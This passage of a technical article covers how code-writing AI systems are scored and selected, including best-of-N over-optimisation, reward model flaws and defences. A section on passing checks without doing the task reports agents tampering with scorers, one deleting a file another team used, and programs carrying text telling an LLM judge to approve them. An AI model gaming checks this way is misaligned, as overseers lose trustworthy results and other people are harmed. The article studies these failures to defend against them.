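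The judging experiment by Crupi and colleagues shows a larger gap. GPT-4-turbo caught at least 88% of the planted bugs but accepted half of the wrong Java functions that language models had written. Part of this gap may come from the choice of functions, since the bugs were planted only in functions the judge had already assessed correctly, which were probably easier to understand.

The 79 defective programs in Farrag's replication had accidental bugs. Farrag's figures imply that judges giving only a verdict accepted these programs about 60% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the programs labelled buggy. Excluding programs whose bugs appear only at numeric limits, the judges still accepted about half. The defective programs had passed the available tests, so their bugs are unusually subtle, and a judge should catch many more of a generator's ordinary mistakes. But if a search filters candidates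 with tests first, the bugs left for the judge to catch are of this subtle kind.

Planted bugs can be hard. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) used a language model to create 12,629 buggy versions of Python programs. Thirteen models were consistently worse at repairing these than the bugs in existing benchmarks. The experiment tested repair rather than judging, but it suggests that the difficulty of planted bugs depends on how they are made.

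A planted set still cannot show which mistakes a particular generator tends to make. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore argues that developers should measure false acceptance on the generator's own wrong answers. A scorer can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its generator makes most often. If the 1.0% rate were three times as high on the generator's own wrong answers, roughly the difference Mahmud found, the ceilings would fall from 96% to 89% and from 49% to 24%.

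## Searching harder against a flawed score

A scorer that rarely overrates wrong programs can still select them often when the search is large. Suppose one wrong program in 200 has a feature that earns it a near-perfect score. The chance that a pool contains at least one such program is 5% for 10 wrong programs and 92% for 500. Best-of-N will return one of these programs unless a correct program scores higher. Over-optimisation means searching so hard for a high score that true quality levels off or falls.

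### How hard best-of-N pushes

To compare searches of different sizes, researchers measure how far the winners differ from ordinary samples. Imagine lining up everything the model might write by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this line. The best of $N$ samples falls at position $u$ with density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

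$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This assumes that no scores tie. The result is 0 for one candidate, 1.4 for ten and 3.6 for a hundred. Each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that the average gain in true quality over a single sample follows the curve

$$R = d\,(A - Bd), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

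Here $A$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $B$ sets how strongly the scorer's flaws then reduce it. The gain is largest at $d = A/(2B)$. With the invented values $A = 1$ and $B = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 147 candidates.

| Candidates | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
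| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

In this example, 10,000 candidates do slightly worse than 10 and cost a thousand times as much.

The experiments behind the curve used models from the GPT-3 era. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and its scores were treated as true quality. Other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its preferences and used to select among answers to general written instructions. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. For code, the curve can hold only over a limited range, because a success rate cannot fall below zero.

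Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to candidates unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn to give higher scores to programs that check for special cases, because such programs are usually better. A large search could then find a high-scoring program with forty such checks and a broken main loop. Random errors in the scores don't explain the fall. Suppose each score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. A candidate that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, so a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

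### What newer tests found

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true quality, and the models that learned from it had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training prompts included code and mathematics. The researchers varied the number of training comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the largest gain achievable with any number of candidates.

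Their theory limits that gain to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the divergence from ordinary sampling, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching harder raises $K$, but once $K$ passes the second term, only more training data can raise the limit. It rises slowly. If every comparison is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

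The measured peaks fitted this pattern well. But for the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted about as well as one based on $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. A team should therefore consider the scorer's training data when choosing the size of its search.

There is less evidence from code. AceCoder's reward model and SWE-RM each did slightly worse in one test as the number of candidates grew, but this could partly be chance. In *StarOR* (2026), where programs solve optimisation problems described in words, accuracy rose from 12.5% with two candidates to 24.9% with 32, and was still rising at that point. But *StarOR* selected programs by agreement among their outputs, so there was no learned score to exploit.

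Image generation also shows little over-optimisation at this scale. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), results over all prompts were still improving at 32 images, but results for prompts with new objects peaked at 20 and were 0.6 points lower at 32.

### A selection rule that need not get worse

Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that best-of-N can get worse as $N$ grows and that another rule avoids this. Their argument starts from the scorer's average squared error over the model's own answers, $\varepsilon^2$. An answer that makes up a share $q$ of those answers contributes $q$ times its own squared error to the average, so its error can be at most

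$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{q}}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that appears once in 100 samples can be overrated by at most 0.2. One that appears once in 2,500 can be overrated by 1, so a worthless answer can get a perfect score. A larger search finds more of these rare answers.

Best-of-Majority discards every answer whose share of the samples is below three-quarters of the correct answer's expected share, then returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. With enough samples, this almost certainly keeps the correct answer and removes very rare answers. The winner must then score at least as high as the correct answer, so its true quality can fall short by at most the sum of the scorer's errors on the two answers. The winner is also common enough to limit the scorer's error on it. Drawing more samples only makes the estimated shares more accurate.

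With 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B, best-of-N solved 83.6% of MATH-500, a majority vote solved 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority solved 86.0% to 87.4%, depending on the threshold. On contest problems from AIME 2024, best-of-N tended to get worse as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority held fairly steady.

Di and colleagues tested only mathematics, where matching answers are easy to identify. Correct programs rarely have identical text, so a system would have to group them by their output. AlphaCode 2 does something similar when it keeps the ten largest groups and then applies its scoring model. The threshold also removes correct programs that are rarer than expected.

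### When scores steer what the model writes

A search can optimize much harder against a score if it scores unfinished programs. Suppose a system writes a program in eight parts, drafts ten versions of each part, and keeps the version with the highest score. Each choice adds 1.4 to the divergence, for a total of 11.2. The system writes as much text as ten whole programs, but best-of-N would need about 200,000 programs to reach the same divergence. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues found that the same divergence can have different effects in different methods.

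Particle resampling is a less greedy version of this idea. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi et al., 2026) applied it to diffusion language models, which start with a fully masked text and fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. The system develops 16 partial programs in parallel, in blocks of 32 tokens. After each block, a reward model or the language model's own confidence determines each partial program's weight. When the weights become too unequal, the system makes 16 random draws from the current programs, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Strong programs tend to get several copies and weak ones tend to disappear.

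Resampling can remove a program that would have turned out correct. Even when all the weights are equal, drawing 16 times with replacement from 16 programs picks only about 10 different ones on average. With Dream-7B on HumanEval, the final 16 programs descended from an average of just 1.3 of the original 16.

The researchers' alternative keeps moderately weighted programs without copying or dropping them, and raises very low weights to a sixteenth of the highest. With this method, an average of 4.7 original programs still had descendants at the end, and coverage rose from 49.4% to 75.0%. When AceCoder's reward model selected the final program, the share of problems solved rose from 48.8% to 67.1%. The weights in these runs came from Dream's own confidence.

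Ahmadi and colleagues also wanted to steer with a reward model for code, but found no suitable one. Most code reward models score only finished programs. The team identified two step-level models, not including FunPRM, which scores a program after each function. Neither of the two had a declared licence, and one was for agents working on codebases. The team therefore used a reward model for mathematics and compared the two resampling methods under its scores.

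| Benchmark | Resampling | Problems solved | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Standard | 50.0% | 59.1% |
| HumanEval | Alternative | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| MBPP | Standard | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| MBPP | Alternative | 41.5% | 60.4% |

The alternative put a correct program in the pool for seven more HumanEval problems but returned a correct one for twelve fewer. The final program was the one with the highest model confidence, and this rule tends to pass over the low-confidence programs the alternative preserves. Both methods used the same mathematics scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm those scores did.

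### Evolutionary search with mixed scores

The evolutionary search system AlphaEvolve selects programs mainly by measured performance, but it can also use a language model's grades for qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity. The search can then raise a program's total score by improving either the grade or the performance, and the grade may be easier to improve.

Measurements alone can guide a search well. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) describes a search for programs that construct numerical operators. An external check accepted 55.0% of the programs when the language model received full measurements of earlier attempts, compared with 13.3% for random search. Language models without an archive of earlier programs did not clearly beat random search.

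An overrated program can also block later progress. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a patch search in which each new attempt starts from the highest-scoring patch so far and the scorer's explanation of what is wrong with it. The new patch replaces the old one only if it scores higher. If the old patch's score is too high, the search may throw away a better patch.

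### Narrow rewards in training

Training on a score changes the model itself, as in the SWE-RM experiment, where a poor reward model made training collapse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A syntax reward gives credit to any program that Python can parse, including all five candidate programs for finding the second-largest number, three of which are wrong. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems solved in one attempt.

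| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 88.4% | 84.8% | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Syntax | 89.6% | 84.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
| Static checking | 85.4% | 85.4% | 67.7% | 73.8% |
| Passing tests | 91.5% | 84.8% | 59.1% | 68.3% |

Static checking looks for errors in code without running it. With the syntax reward, DiffuCoder solved 26 fewer of the 164 problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, which write from left to right, were barely affected. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that diffusion models are more prone to exploiting an easy reward. But DiffuCoder also got worse when it was rewarded for passing tests, so the narrowness of the syntax reward probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

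A larger search can also be of little use if the filter is flawed. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write programs for contest problems, then trained it on 1,300 of those programs. Training on programs that passed all their tests raised the model's success rate on new problems from 20.4% to 25.5%. Training on programs that passed at least half their tests but not all raised it by only 2.1 points. Generating four times as many candidates added 1.6 points when the filter kept only programs that passed every test, and made no clear difference when it kept the partly correct ones.

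In this kind of training, false acceptance did far more harm than false rejection. Hiding three-quarters of the correct programs had almost no effect, while letting wrong programs make up a quarter of the training set lowered performance by 1.6 points. Reinforcement learning is different because a false rejection trains the model to avoid a working program.

### Passing the check without doing the task

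Some candidates get a high score by defeating the check. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

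Even a low cheating rate matters when a system makes many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of cheating, there is a 12% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will cheat. At 8.0%, the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon, the chance is 74%. These figures assume that the agent is equally likely to cheat on every task. If cheating is concentrated in a few kinds of task, fewer pools of 16 will include cheating attempts, but the affected pools will include more of them. When cheating earns full marks, best-of-N selection does not favor honest attempts over cheating ones.

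LLM judges have similar weaknesses. In GameCraft-Bench, models write complete video games and a GPT-5.5 judge grades them as they run. Zhou and colleagues found that replacing plain coloured shapes with artwork multiplied the judge's art score by 1.8 without changing the game's code. Even randomly chosen images raised the score, though better artwork may deserve a higher one. Candidate programs may also contain text aimed at the judge, such as an instruction to approve the program.

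### Defences

The simplest defence is to keep some tests out of the search and use them only for a final check. A program that exploits a gap in the search's tests may then fail, provided the held-out tests don't have the same gap. But if a team keeps searching until something passes the held-out tests, those tests become part of the score too. The search and grading tests can also overlap in benchmarks. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that the three tests shown in each MBPP prompt are also used to grade the program, and that HumanEval's examples reappear among its hidden tests. A method that selects a program with the visible tests is therefore using tests that will also grade it.

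Another defence is to stop early. A team can measure success at several pool sizes on tasks with known answers and stop at the size where success levels off. The exact stopping point often matters little. In the invented example that peaks at 147 candidates, any pool size from 30 to 1,000 gives at least 95% of the best gain. But one stopping point may not suit every kind of task, as the image prompts with new objects showed.

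Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that using groups of reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but does not eliminate it. Organisations usually train only one reward model for each domain, the paper notes, and it proposes a more cautious selection method for that case. In training, adding scores together can lower performance. DiffuCoder solved 47.6% of HumanEval after training on a sum of rewards for correct format and passing tests, less than with either reward alone. Introducing four rewards in stages raised this to 64.6%, close to its starting score.

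In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show what happens when the program writer and the test writer share a mistake. They added a misleading sentence to programming tasks without changing the hidden tests. In a task that asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, the sentence might suggest that lists never contain repeated values, and both writers could then ignore duplicates.

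With 64 candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the misleading sentences lowered the share of problems solved from 85.8% to 72.0%. About half of this loss came from lower coverage, which fell from 90.5% to 84.0%. The rest came from worse selection, as the share of problems where the system had a correct program but returned a wrong one rose from 4.7% to 12.0%. Removing the sentence from only the test writer's instructions, while keeping the same candidates, reduced these selection errors.

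Generating more tests or more candidates from the same instructions helped only a little. Checks designed to work regardless of the misleading sentence helped more, with a gain of 5.4 points. He and colleagues could also use the candidates' results on the generated tests, along with similar evidence, to predict which tasks would go wrong, with an AUC of 0.846. A system could use these predictions to decide which tasks need an independent check, instead of running one on every task.
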